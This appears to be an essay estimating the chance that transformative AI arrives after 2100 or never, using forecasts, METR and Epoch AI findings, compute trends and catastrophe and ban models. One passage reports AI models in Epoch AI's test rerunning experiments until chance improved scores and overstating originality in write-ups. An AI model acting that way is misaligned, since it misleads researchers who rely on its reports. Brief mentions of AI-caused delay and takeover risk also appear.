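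The starting estimate still matters, even when the evidence is strong. The table applies three likelihood ratios to Davidson's high, central and low estimates for AGI. The ratio of 8 moves Davidson's central estimate to Karnofsky's one third.

| Likelihood ratio | Starting from a 65% late-or-never share | Starting from 80% | Starting from 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 19% | 33% | 70% |
| 36 | 5% | 10% | 35% |
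| 100 | 2% | 4% | 16% |

Several weaker pieces of evidence can combine to give a ratio of 36. Two independent pieces with a ratio of 6 each would be enough, as would six with a ratio of 2 each. But much of the evidence about AI is not independent. Better benchmark scores, rising revenue and new mathematical proofs may all result from the same growth in computation, and multiplying their ratios as if they were independent would exaggerate their combined strength. Expert surveys are not independent either, because the experts have seen the same systems.

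A single ratio also treats "late" and "never" alike, although the evidence may affect them differently. Suppose that the 80% consists of 68 points for "late" and 12 for "impossible", and that today's AI is 50 times as probable if AGI arrives by 2100 as if it arrives late, but only 10 times as probable as if AGI is impossible. The late-or-never share then falls to about 11%, roughly 6 points for "late" and 5 for "impossible". The proportion of that share assigned to "impossible" rises from 15% to nearly half.

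## Recent progress and the chance that it stalls

Forecasts based on capability trends start from the evidence that Davidson's base rate leaves out. The forecaster measures some ability of AI systems over several years, fits a curve to the results and finds the date at which the curve crosses a threshold. A common measure is the length of software task that AI can complete, which METR calls the time horizon. If the horizon is now *h* and doubles every *d* years, it reaches a threshold *H* after:

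years to threshold = d × log₂(H/h)

The table gives the wait from METR's May 2026 result of 3.1 hours, using invented thresholds and doubling times.

| Threshold | Doublings needed | Wait if the horizon doubles every six months | Wait if it doubles every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 9.3 | 5 years | 19 years |
| A 40-year career (80,000 hours) | 14.7 | 7 years | 29 years |
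| A million working years | 29.3 | 15 years | 59 years |

Even the longest of these waits ends before 2100. An exponential trend that continues will reach any finite threshold, so a forecast of this kind leaves much probability after 2100 only if the trend might break or if no finite time horizon is enough. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that perhaps no finite horizon is enough for the milestone they used it to predict, which is when an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up those engineers, but an exponential trend in that quantity also reaches any finite level.

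The chance of a break can be written as a product:

late-or-never share = P(trend breaks before the threshold) × P(no recovery by 2100, given a break)

Suppose the threshold for transformative AI is seven years away on the current trend, and the trend has a 5% chance of breaking each year. The chance that it breaks before the threshold is reached is 30%. If there is a 40% chance that progress then fails to recover by 2100, the chance that transformative AI arrives after 2100 or never is 12%. The trend provides almost no evidence for the 40% figure, because it covers only years in which progress continued.

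### Long tails behind early medians

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027. That was the forecasters' single most likely year, and their medians were somewhat later. In January 2026 several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, had pushed back its forecast. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) replied in *Clarifying How Our AI Timelines Forecasts Have Changed Since AI 2027* that the newspapers had compared an old most likely year with a new median. The two can differ by years when a distribution has a long tail.

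In forecasts dated January 26, 2026, Kokotajlo's 80% interval for artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best human experts, ran from 2027 to 2195, and Lifland's ran from 2028 to 2165. Both forecasters therefore gave at least a 10% chance that superintelligence arrives after 2100 or never. Kokotajlo's interval ended about 70 years later than Ord's interval for transformative AI, although Kokotajlo's median was much earlier.

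That forecast probably extends so far mostly because its milestone is superintelligence. In March, Kokotajlo's 90th percentile for AI that matches top human experts was 25 years away, around 2051, more than a century earlier than his 90th percentile for superintelligence. AI that matches top experts should be enough to transform the world, so the earlier date is the better guide to transformative AI. It implies a less than 10% chance that transformative AI arrives after 2100 or never.

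According to the January clarification, AGI and superintelligence will also eventually be built. Taken literally, this means there is no chance that they never arrive, so all of the probability beyond 2195 is for a late arrival.

### The November update

The AI Futures Project's forecast dates moved earlier during 2026. In April, Kokotajlo moved his median for the automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). The group's dates changed little in August. The larger change came in November, when the group forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027.

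Lifland and colleagues took METR's estimate for Anthropic to mean that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. In August even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November. They then tried several ways of forecasting the AI researcher:

- Extending the recent improvement in AI's research taste, its skill at choosing promising experiments, gives a date in the second half of 2027.
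- Extending Anthropic's figures on the automation of its research tasks gives late 2027.
- Extending employees' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028.
- Keeping only those runs of the group's own model that match METR's estimate gives a median of February 2027.

The first three methods extend a curve, so they give no probability of a stall. The fourth can include slow futures, but only the kinds its model can represent. It also discards many of these by keeping only the runs with fast progress in 2026.

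The update's 35–65% chance that AI surpasses top experts before 2028 leaves 35–65% for later dates, but doesn't determine how much of that falls after 2100. Even a large increase in the chance of early arrival can leave about half the probability of very late arrival in place. As a rough example, a forecaster might give 10% to dates before 2028 and 10% to dates after 2195, approximately as Kokotajlo did for superintelligence in January. If the first figure rises to between 35% and 65% and the probability of all later dates shrinks in proportion, the probability after 2195 falls to between 4% and 7%.

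The surprise is also a reason for caution about any tail probability taken from the model. The acceleration had a probability below 4% under the model, which suggests that something in the model was wrong, and Lifland and colleagues could not establish what. The model might also underestimate the chance of a stall.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The strongest recent evidence for a small chance that transformative AI arrives after 2100 or never is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over eleven weeks, a team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff reviewed Anthropic's internal data and held about fifteen interviews. Their main measure was the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks.

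Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

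METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but it had no decisive evidence and Anthropic's staff disagreed with one another, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). In informal polls, some employees put the speed-up as high as 12-fold, but METR gave those answers little weight. Outsiders can't check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

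In the calculation above, faster progress lowers the chance that transformative AI arrives after 2100 or never, because the trend has less time to break before reaching the threshold. If the pace doubles, so that the threshold is three and a half years away instead of seven, the chance that the trend breaks first falls from 30% to 16%, and the chance of arrival after 2100 or never falls from 12% to about 7%.

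METR's finding is also evidence about whether this is an easy, hard or impossible world. The first worked example, which mixed the three, gave a 19% chance that transformative AI arrives after 2100 or never. That chance falls to 11% if a forecaster chose the example's weights before learning of the finding and thinks the finding is twice as likely in an easy world as in the others. If the finding is only 1.3 times as likely in an easy world, the chance falls to about 16%.

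A ratio close to 1 is defensible because the index covers tasks with clear answers, and AI could improve quickly at those even if the remaining obstacles lie elsewhere. On the other side, METR is confident that faster growth in training computation didn't cause the acceleration, and Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. A year is short compared with the 74 left until the end of 2100, but it may be long enough according to the AI Futures Project's forecasts.

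Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. This is a reason to distrust high estimates of the chance that transformative AI arrives after 2100 or never when they come from groups that expected slow progress. It is a weaker reason to dismiss a stall, because a forecaster who misjudges the speed of a trend can still be right that it will end.

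Many people have changed their views since METR's assessment, though many sceptics remain. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030 and that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a risk of AI takeover within a year.

### Can AI invent the next method?

To overcome every remaining obstacle to progress, AI will probably have to invent new methods as well as speed up people's work. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether AI can invent such methods. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips, without internet access, to find a new technique for improving a language model after its initial training. It compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human invention that neither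 model had seen, in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

Sol achieved 35% of the human technique's gain on a generous count, but its method slowed training considerably. Adjusting for the slowdown reduces the figure to 15%, and even that seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced better scores, and their write-ups overstated how original the results were.

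Two newer models had probably seen the human paper during training. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly reproducing the published technique, but still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 tried to reproduce it and gave up after several failed experiments. The models therefore had trouble both thinking of a good idea and carrying one out.

These results don't contradict METR's, because METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, although researchers described "signs of life". AI can double the pace of research by writing code and running experiments while people supply the ideas. The probability that transformative AI arrives after 2100 or never therefore depends mainly on what happens when people run out of ideas that are quick to find. Progress may continue without a break if AI can supply new ones.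 Otherwise, AI may only make the plateau arrive sooner.

One test with one target technique is weak evidence for a plateau lasting 74 years. Owen and Bye themselves call progress exceptionally fast and say that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* draws a similar conclusion about current agents from two case studies and argues that most benchmarks of AI research cover only narrow tasks with easily verified results.

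Ord's reasons for longer timelines fit this evidence, although they predate METR's assessment by four months. Ord told Wiblin that the trial-and-error training behind recent progress in mathematics and coding suits few other skills. An AI learning to run a café profitably this way, he said, would first have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones. He also thinks AI-driven research may speed up for a while and then level off, either because each advance makes the next one harder or because it reaches some fundamental limit.

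Some of Ord's other reasons point to a delay in transformative AI but don't make arrival after 2100 much more likely. A superintelligent system might lack the practical experience to run a large company, and running more copies wouldn't let it experience a business cycle that hasn't happened yet. Ord puts the resulting lag at six months to 20 years, depending on the job. If the system arrived in 2035, a 20-year lag would end in 2055. A large probability of arrival after 2100 or never would require an obstacle that could last for most of a century, such as a missing concept or a kind of skill that no known training method can teach.

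### Why the yearly chance may fall

Developers improve AI partly by using more money, chips and electricity each year, and these inputs can't keep growing at their present rates. If transformative AI hasn't arrived by the time growth slows, the chance that it arrives in any later year should be lower. According to this front-loading argument, an unusually large part of the probability should fall in the next decade or two, while growth is still rapid.

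If each tenfold increase in effective compute is equally likely to produce transformative AI, the hazard is proportional to the base-10 logarithm of yearly growth in effective compute. That logarithm is 1.03 at the 10.7-fold growth estimated for recent years. If growth fell to 1.8-fold, the logarithm would be 0.26, and the hazard would fall to a quarter of its earlier level.

In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. In November, Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, largely because of newer chips, and it expects that pace to slow too.

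If chip sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year until the end of 2040, the computing power sold each year would be about 370,000 times today's. Even if the price of computation halved every two and a half years, as Cotra assumed, spending would still have to rise about 7,700-fold. Spending that started at $100 billion a year would reach $770 trillion a year, several times the output of the world economy.

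Electricity sets a limit even sooner. If chips also double in energy efficiency every two years, their electricity use grows about 1.8-fold a year. At that rate, an industry using 1% of the world's present supply would need all of it in about eight years. Ord adds that some of the early growth came from switching existing chip production to AI, which manufacturers can do only once. After that, they have to build new factories.

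Revenue can postpone the slowdown by paying for more chips. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold on an annualised basis early in 2026. But a business with $100 billion in revenue that grew tenfold every year would exceed today's world output in just over three years, so this growth must also slow soon. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), whose median forecasts for transformative AI are early, also expected a slowdown. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, they expected progress to slow as growth in training computation and in the number of human researchers slowed, unless the automation of research made up the difference.

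Cotra's August 2022 forecast gave transformative AI a 35% chance of arriving by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. This means that if it hasn't already arrived, its chance of arriving in a given year averages about 6% from 2036 to 2040 but only 2% in the following decade. One objection is that such a sharp drop requires confidence that growth will slow around 2040. A forecaster who is unsure of the date should average over many possible dates, which makes the decline more gradual but doesn't remove it.

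A more serious objection is that progress may not depend so closely on these inputs. The logarithmic growth rate of chip sales roughly halved after 2023, yet METR found that progress at Anthropic sped up. If AI now does research that once needed more people, the hazard could stay high or rise after chip growth slows. But AI systems that do research also need chips, to run on and to test their ideas, and nobody knows how far better ideas can substitute for more experiments. The front-loading argument is therefore strongest if AI remains a research assistant.

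### If nothing has arrived by 2040

The three-part mixture shows how a forecaster should respond to a long wait. The last column adds front-loading, which assumes that the annual hazard in easy worlds falls from 8% to 2% after 2040.

| No arrival by the end of | Easy | Hard | Impossible | Late-or-never share | Share with front-loading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 75% | 20% | 5% | 19% | 26% |
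| 2030 | 69% | 25% | 6% | 24% | 33% |
| 2035 | 59% | 32% | 8% | 32% | 43% |
| 2040 | 50% | 40% | 11% | 40% | 55% |

At the end of 2026, the forecaster gives a 47% chance that transformative AI won't have arrived by the end of 2040, and a 19% chance that it won't have arrived by the end of 2100. If it hasn't arrived by the end of 2040, the chance that it arrives after 2100 or never rises to about 40%, and the chance that it never arrives rises from 5% to nearly 11%. Even then, half of the probability is on easy worlds, because 14 years without success are not very surprising when the chance of success is 8% a year.

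They would be far more surprising to someone who expects transformative AI within two or three years. Suppose the hazard in easy worlds is 50% a year, without front-loading, and everything else stays the same. If transformative AI has not arrived by the end of 2030, the late-or-never share rises from 19% to 64%. People with very early medians should therefore be the quickest to raise their late-or-never share if their predictions fail, unless they have a good explanation for the failure, such as a deliberate slowdown.

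### Signs of a stall

Forecasters could see evidence of a stall before 2040. It would probably appear first in measurements of AI, though each sign could have other causes.

| Observation | Why it would suggest a stall | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on new, difficult tests stay flat for two years while effective compute keeps growing | More computation no longer buys more ability | Poor tests, or stronger models that companies keep internal |
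| AI keeps failing to match new human inventions in repeats of Epoch AI's test | AI can't supply the missing ideas | An unusually hard set of inventions |
| AI automates coding fully but makes no headway in choosing research questions | The remaining tasks need a different kind of ability | Companies choosing to keep people in charge |
| Revenue and chip orders shrink together | Investors no longer expect large gains | A recession, or a shortage of electricity |

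Epoch AI has started tracking the third sign. It divides the work of a frontier AI company into more than sixty tasks and rates how far current AI automates each one, on a scale from 0 to 5. If ratings stopped rising across whole categories while others reached 5, that would show where progress had stalled.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Once models have nearly solved a test, their scores on it stay flat however fast they improve, so a plateau on old benchmarks is not evidence of a stall.

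A real plateau would change a forecast much more than the absence of transformative AI alone. In the mixture without front-loading, two more years without transformative AI raise the late-or-never share from 19% to only 21%. Suppose scores on good new tests also stay flat for those two years, and that this has a 5% chance of happening in an easy world and a 40% chance in a hard or impossible one. The late-or-never share would then be about 57% by the end of 2028.

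## Catastrophe, war or a lasting ban before AI arrives

The third reason transformative AI might not arrive by 2100 is that a catastrophe or a ban could stop AI research first. Surveys leave out this possibility when respondents are told to assume that science continues without disruption.

### A race between two events

Statisticians use the term "competing risks" for events where whichever happens first settles the outcome. Suppose that transformative AI has a constant hazard *a* and a civilisation-ending catastrophe has a constant hazard *c*. The chance that neither has happened after *t* years is e^(−(a+c)t). Multiplying this by *c* gives the rate at which catastrophe wins the race at time *t*, and adding up over all times gives:

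P(catastrophe first) = ∫₀^∞ c e^(−(a+c)t) dt = c/(a + c)

The chance that catastrophe comes before transformative AI is its share of the combined annual hazard of catastrophe and AI arrival. If the annual hazard of catastrophe is 0.2%, catastrophe comes first about 4% of the time when the annual hazard of AI arrival is 5%, and 17% of the time when it is 1%. Shorter AI timelines therefore lower the chance that a catastrophe prevents transformative AI from ever arriving.

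They change the late-or-never share less. When *a* is 1%, adding the catastrophe raises that share from 48% to 51%. When *a* is 5%, it raises the share from 2.5% to 5.9%, which is almost the same increase. When *a* is low, many of the catastrophes happen in worlds where transformative AI would have arrived after 2100 anyway.

### Estimates of catastrophe from causes other than AI

A catastrophe counts here only if it happens before transformative AI arrives, which rules out any caused by transformative AI itself. A weaker AI system could still cause one that counts, for example by helping someone design a deadly virus.

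Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice* estimates the risk of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at one in six, including a one in ten risk from AI. Ord defines existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, whether through extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation or a permanent dystopia.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked narrower questions in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Hadshar reports that it defined extinction as the human population falling below 5,000, and catastrophe as more than 10% of humans dying within five years.

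| Cause | Ord: existential catastrophe by 2120 | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters: over 10% die, by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.074% | 4% |
| Engineered pandemics | 3.3% | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| Natural pandemics | 0.01% | 0.0018% | 1% |
| Asteroids, volcanoes and other natural causes | 0.01% | 0.0043% | 0.05% |
| Climate change and other environmental damage | 0.2% | | |
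| Other and unforeseen human-made risks | 5.3% | | |
| All of these together | about 9% | 0.09% | 5.9% |
| AI, for comparison | 10% | 0.38% | 2.1% |

Ord's total for causes other than AI is about a hundred times the superforecasters' figure for extinction, partly because Ord also counts collapse and dystopia. More than half of Ord's 9% also comes from two broad categories that the tournament didn't ask about separately. One covers dystopias, nanotechnology, contact with aliens and a few other named dangers, and the other covers unforeseen dangers.

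Not all of the outcomes in that 9% would prevent transformative AI from arriving. A permanent dystopia might keep developing AI, perhaps to watch its citizens. Ord's figure also covers a whole century, so it includes disasters that would happen after transformative AI arrives.

Ord warns that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* argues that even this range is too precise, and that uncertainty spanning orders of magnitude may be appropriate after a decade of research.

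In the tournament described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. These totals include AI, and the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI at 3%. Subtracting that from the experts' 6% leaves roughly 3% for all other causes, though medians from different groups don't subtract exactly.

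These figures must be converted to yearly chances before they can be compared with a hazard. If the chance of an event between the start of 2023 and the end of 2100 is R, the constant yearly chance is 1 − (1 − R)^(1/78). An analysis of the *dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* applied this formula to the tournament. Ord's estimate covers 100 years, so its exponent is 1/100.

| Estimate, excluding AI | Yearly hazard | Comes before AI if *a* is 5% | Comes before AI if *a* is 1% |
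|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, extinction | 0.001% | 0.02% | 0.1% |
| Experts, extinction | 0.04% | 0.8% | 4% |
| Ord, existential catastrophe | 0.09% | 1.8% | 8% |
| Illustrative figure used above | 0.2% | 4% | 17% |

The illustrative 0.2% is pessimistic, since it is more than twice Ord's figure. A constant hazard is a reasonable simplification for nuclear war, because the superforecasters' chances of a nuclear catastrophe by 2030, 2050 and 2100 imply about 0.06% a year until 2030, 0.07% from 2030 to 2050 and 0.04% from 2050 to 2100.

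It is hard to decide whether to trust the experts' estimates or the superforecasters'. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion, with rewards for good arguments, barely changed either group's estimates. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Concern about existential risk is common in that movement, so the expert sample may have been unusually pessimistic.

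By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found that experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate, and that their accuracy had no clear relationship with their views on long-term risk. Both groups underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, to AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad as early as it did. This mistake affects *a*, which is a reason to think that catastrophe will come before transformative AI less often than the forecasters' own views of AI would imply.

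### Collapse followed by recovery

Most catastrophes would leave survivors. By the superforecasters' estimates, a nuclear catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity is 54 times as likely as nuclear extinction. If civilisation recovers from such a disaster, people can resume AI research, so the disaster delays transformative AI but doesn't add to the chance that it never arrives.

Bridget Williams, writing for the Forecasting Research Institute, describes another forecast of damage on this scale. Experts and superforecasters both gave about a 6% chance that world production of primary crops will fall by at least 70% within a three-year period before 2100. Most teams thought nuclear war was the most likely cause. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, 6% is about 0.08% a year. In the race formula, the chance that such a collapse comes before both transformative AI and the end of 2100 is about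 1.5% if *a* is 5%, and 4% if *a* is 1%.

Not all of those famines would delay AI past 2100. A famine that set research back 30 years would still leave researchers three decades before 2100 if it struck in 2040, but no time if it struck in 2080.

Forecasters generally expect humanity to have plenty of time for another attempt. Williams reports that the median expert put human extinction in the year 6261, and the median superforecaster in the year 15,000. If people survived until 6261 and transformative AI had only a 0.1% chance of arriving each year, the chance of it arriving by then would be about 99%. A collapse could still prevent it permanently if the survivors never rebuilt an industrial economy, but the tournament's questions on population and crops don't measure the chance of that.

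A world war is much more likely than the collapse of civilisation. A member of the forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) noted that Metaculus put the chance of a third world war by 2050 at 20%, and guessed that a war between the United States and China, or between Russia and NATO, would have about a 50% chance of killing 10 million people. That is just over 0.1% of humanity. Such a war could destroy chip factories and delay AI by years without ending civilisation.

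### Ten conditions for transformative AGI

A well-known forecast, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), estimates the probability of disruptions of this milder kind. It multiplies the probabilities of ten conditions. They wrote it for an Open Philanthropy essay contest, and Sanders worked at OpenAI.

Their threshold is higher than the one for transformative AI defined at the start. Transformative AGI must be able to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less, and companies must already have deployed it at scale. Each probability assumes that the conditions above it hold.

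| Condition | By 2043 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% | 85% |
| AGI can learn faster than people do | 40% | No longer a constraint |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour for the equivalent of one worker | 16% | 75% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% | 90% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows enough | 46% | 99% |
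| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 90% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | 95% |
| War doesn't derail progress | 70% | 90% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% | 95% |
| Depressions don't derail progress | 95% | 98% |
| All ten | 0.4% | 41% |

The last five are the derailment factors. For 2043, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reached them as follows:

- **Regulation:** they guessed a 30% chance that people would stall the technology, since computers that think and talk would threaten jobs and national security.
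- **AI-caused delay:** they gave a 10% chance that early AGI systems would slow further progress or advise people to do so, perhaps because the systems foresaw a disaster.
- **War:** they put the chance of a severe war at 40%, mostly because China might invade Taiwan, which made 92% of the most advanced chips in 2019. They gave such a war a 75% chance of delaying AGI beyond the deadline, and 40% × 75% = 30%.
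- **Pandemics:** they allowed 5% for natural pandemics and 5% for engineered ones.
- **Depression:** they assumed a 10% chance of a depression within 20 years, and that half of all depressions would delay AGI for long enough to matter.

The five technical conditions have about a 1% chance of all being met by 2043, and the derailment factors cut this to 0.4%. The low result therefore comes mainly from the technical conditions, especially the 16% chance given to the one on running costs.

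The technical conditions have a 57% chance of all being met by 2100, and the derailment factors reduce the chance of transformative AI by then to 41%. The remaining 59% is the chance that it arrives later or never, with 43 points due to technical failure and 16 to derailment. Derailment matters less for 2100 than for earlier dates because a war or depression could delay research for decades and still leave time to finish.

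### Objections to the chain

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders concede that multiplying ten probabilities is almost certain to give a low answer. They cite the statistician Nate Silver, who in 2015 divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages. Silver gave Trump a 50% chance of surviving each stage, or about 2% overall, but Trump won. A candidate who has survived five stages is probably stronger than expected, so the chance of surviving the sixth should be above 50%. Chances of 50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 95%, for example, would have given 14% overall.

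Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that they allowed for this. Their 46% for chips and electricity assumes that cheap, capable AGI already exists, and they would have given a far lower figure otherwise. Critics doubted that they had done the same for the derailment factors. A world that has greatly expanded chip production probably depends less on Taiwan, so an invasion would do less damage. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders accepted that they may have relied too much on where companies make chips today.

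Critics also thought the list left out other routes. Better algorithms can compensate for expensive chips, and more intelligent AI can work with clumsier robots, so falling short on one condition need not prevent transformative AI. AI that automated research might transform the world before anyone had built cheap robots. The paper replies that its conditions are general enough to cover many routes, but its own definition requires robots and a $25 wage. Transformative AI defined by comparison with the Industrial Revolution could arrive without either.

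Surprises can also speed up progress. One critic raised an estimated chance of AGI by 2043 from 0.4% to about 14% by adding three favourable shocks, each with a 5% chance of happening, any of which could put the world on course for AGI by then. The critic invented the 5% figures, but the exercise shows how much a very low estimate depends on listing only things that can go wrong.

These objections weaken the 2100 estimate less, because most of its factors are already close to 100%. Removing the robot condition, for example, raises the chance of arrival only from 41% to 45%. The derailment factors are more doubtful. They imply a 28% chance that something blocks an otherwise successful effort until after 2100, including 10% for war alone. The tournament's superforecasters gave only a 4% chance of a nuclear catastrophe by then, and many such catastrophes would not stop research for the rest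 of the century. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders present the 2100 figures as a reasonable guess and don't derive them as they did the 2043 figures.

They also advise anyone who expects transformative AGI within five or ten years to reduce the derailment figures substantially. A 28% chance over 77 years is about 0.4% a year, or about 2% over five years.

That calculation assumes that the risk of derailment doesn't depend on how fast AI improves. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect faster progress to make war and regulation more likely. A government that sees a rival close to AGI might attack, and voters who see their jobs disappearing might demand a ban. If faster progress raises *a* from 1% to 5% and *c* from 0.2% to 1%, the derailing event still comes first 17% of the time. Short timelines make it less likely that an asteroid or natural pandemic comes first, but they may not do the same for wars and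 bans that AI provokes.

### What a ban would need to last past 2100

Societies have held back technologies before. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders list biological weapons since about the 1940s, nuclear power since the 1970s, human cloning since the 1990s and the editing of inheritable human genes since about 2017. They also list genetic tests sold directly to American consumers, which regulators held back only from 2013 to 2017.

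A ban on transformative AI that began in 2027 would have to last 74 years to reach the end of 2100. To have an even chance of lasting that long, its chance of failing each year must stay below about 0.9%. Three things make it difficult to keep the chance that low.

Governments would first have to detect violations of a ban. Large training runs are fairly easy to find today, because they need thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. Inspectors could watch the few companies that make the most advanced chips, as well as the data centres that use them.

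Cheaper computing would gradually make those methods useless. Cotra assumed a limit on how cheap computing could become this century. At that limit, a dollar would buy about 2.5 million times as much computation as in 2025, so a training run that cost $1 billion in 2025 would cost $400. Better algorithms would reduce the cost further. A lasting ban would have to restrict progress in chips and algorithms as well as large training runs, or inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary offices and homes. A ban might itself slow the fall in prices, since AI companies fund much of the current investment in chips, but computers have many other uses.

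Every capable country would also have to keep complying. If ten countries could each build transformative AI, and each had an independent 0.1% chance of defecting per year, the ban would have a 48% chance of surviving to the end of 2100. If each country's annual chance of defecting were 0.5%, the ban's chance of surviving that long would be only 2.5%. Countries may be strongly tempted to defect, because the first to do so could gain a large economic and military advantage. Breaking the treaty against biological weapons offered a smaller advantage, but the Soviet Union still ran a large secret programme after signing it in 1972.

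If a forecaster gives a 20% chance that governments impose a worldwide ban before transformative AI arrives, these two survival rates add about 10 percentage points and half a point, respectively, to the chance that it arrives after 2100 or never. Neither adds directly to the chance that it never arrives, because a ban with a constant chance of failing must eventually fail. Supporters of a ban may also want it to end. A moratorium in Ord's sense, for example, could end if safety research succeeded. But a long ban leaves more time for other disasters to happen. Ord's estimates imply about a 6.5% chance of an existential catastrophe during a 74-year ban.

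The main pacing proposals of 2026 are much more limited than a lasting ban. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

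Ten waits of 90 days would add about two and a half years. Even a three-year halt, starting now, would raise the late-or-never share in the first worked example only from 19.0% to 19.2%. Such proposals could matter more as a first step, since the inspectors and agreements needed for a short delay would make a longer one easier. They could also make a long ban less likely, if a slower pace prevented an accident that would lead people to demand one.

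### Why the cause matters for planning

Work on a stable climate, good institutions and safe storage of nuclear waste still benefits people in 2150 if a ban holds, but not if humanity is extinct. A planner estimating the value of this work without transformative AI should therefore leave out the worlds where civilisation has ended. Work that prevents the catastrophe is an exception, because it can keep those worlds from coming about.

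A collapse from which people recover falls between the two. It might destroy most of what earlier generations built, but make seed stores and printed engineering manuals far more valuable than today.

This correction is proportionally largest for people who expect AI soon. The following example uses Ord's catastrophe hazard of 0.09% a year and assumes, for simplicity, that every such catastrophe ends civilisation. With an AI hazard of 1% a year, the late-or-never share is 49%, and about 5 of those 49 percentage points are cases where civilisation has ended. With an AI hazard of 5% a year, the share is only 4%, and civilisation has ended in more than two fifths of those cases. Someone who expects AI soon and counts the whole 4% as a future in which other long-term work proves useful would overstate the probability of that future by about three quarters.

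## Why cause prioritization should not cut the distribution off

Cause prioritization means deciding which problems should get the next dollar or hour of work. Transformative AI complicates the decision because its arrival might multiply a programme's benefits, end them or make the programme unnecessary. A programme's expected value is its value in each timeline, weighted by the probability of that timeline. If *q* is the late-or-never share, and all timelines fall into two groups, the rule is:

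expected value = (1 − q) × (value if AI arrives by 2100) + q × (value if it doesn't)

Truncating the forecast at 2100 sets *q* to zero, so anything the programme would achieve if transformative AI arrives later or never gets no weight.

### Two programmes

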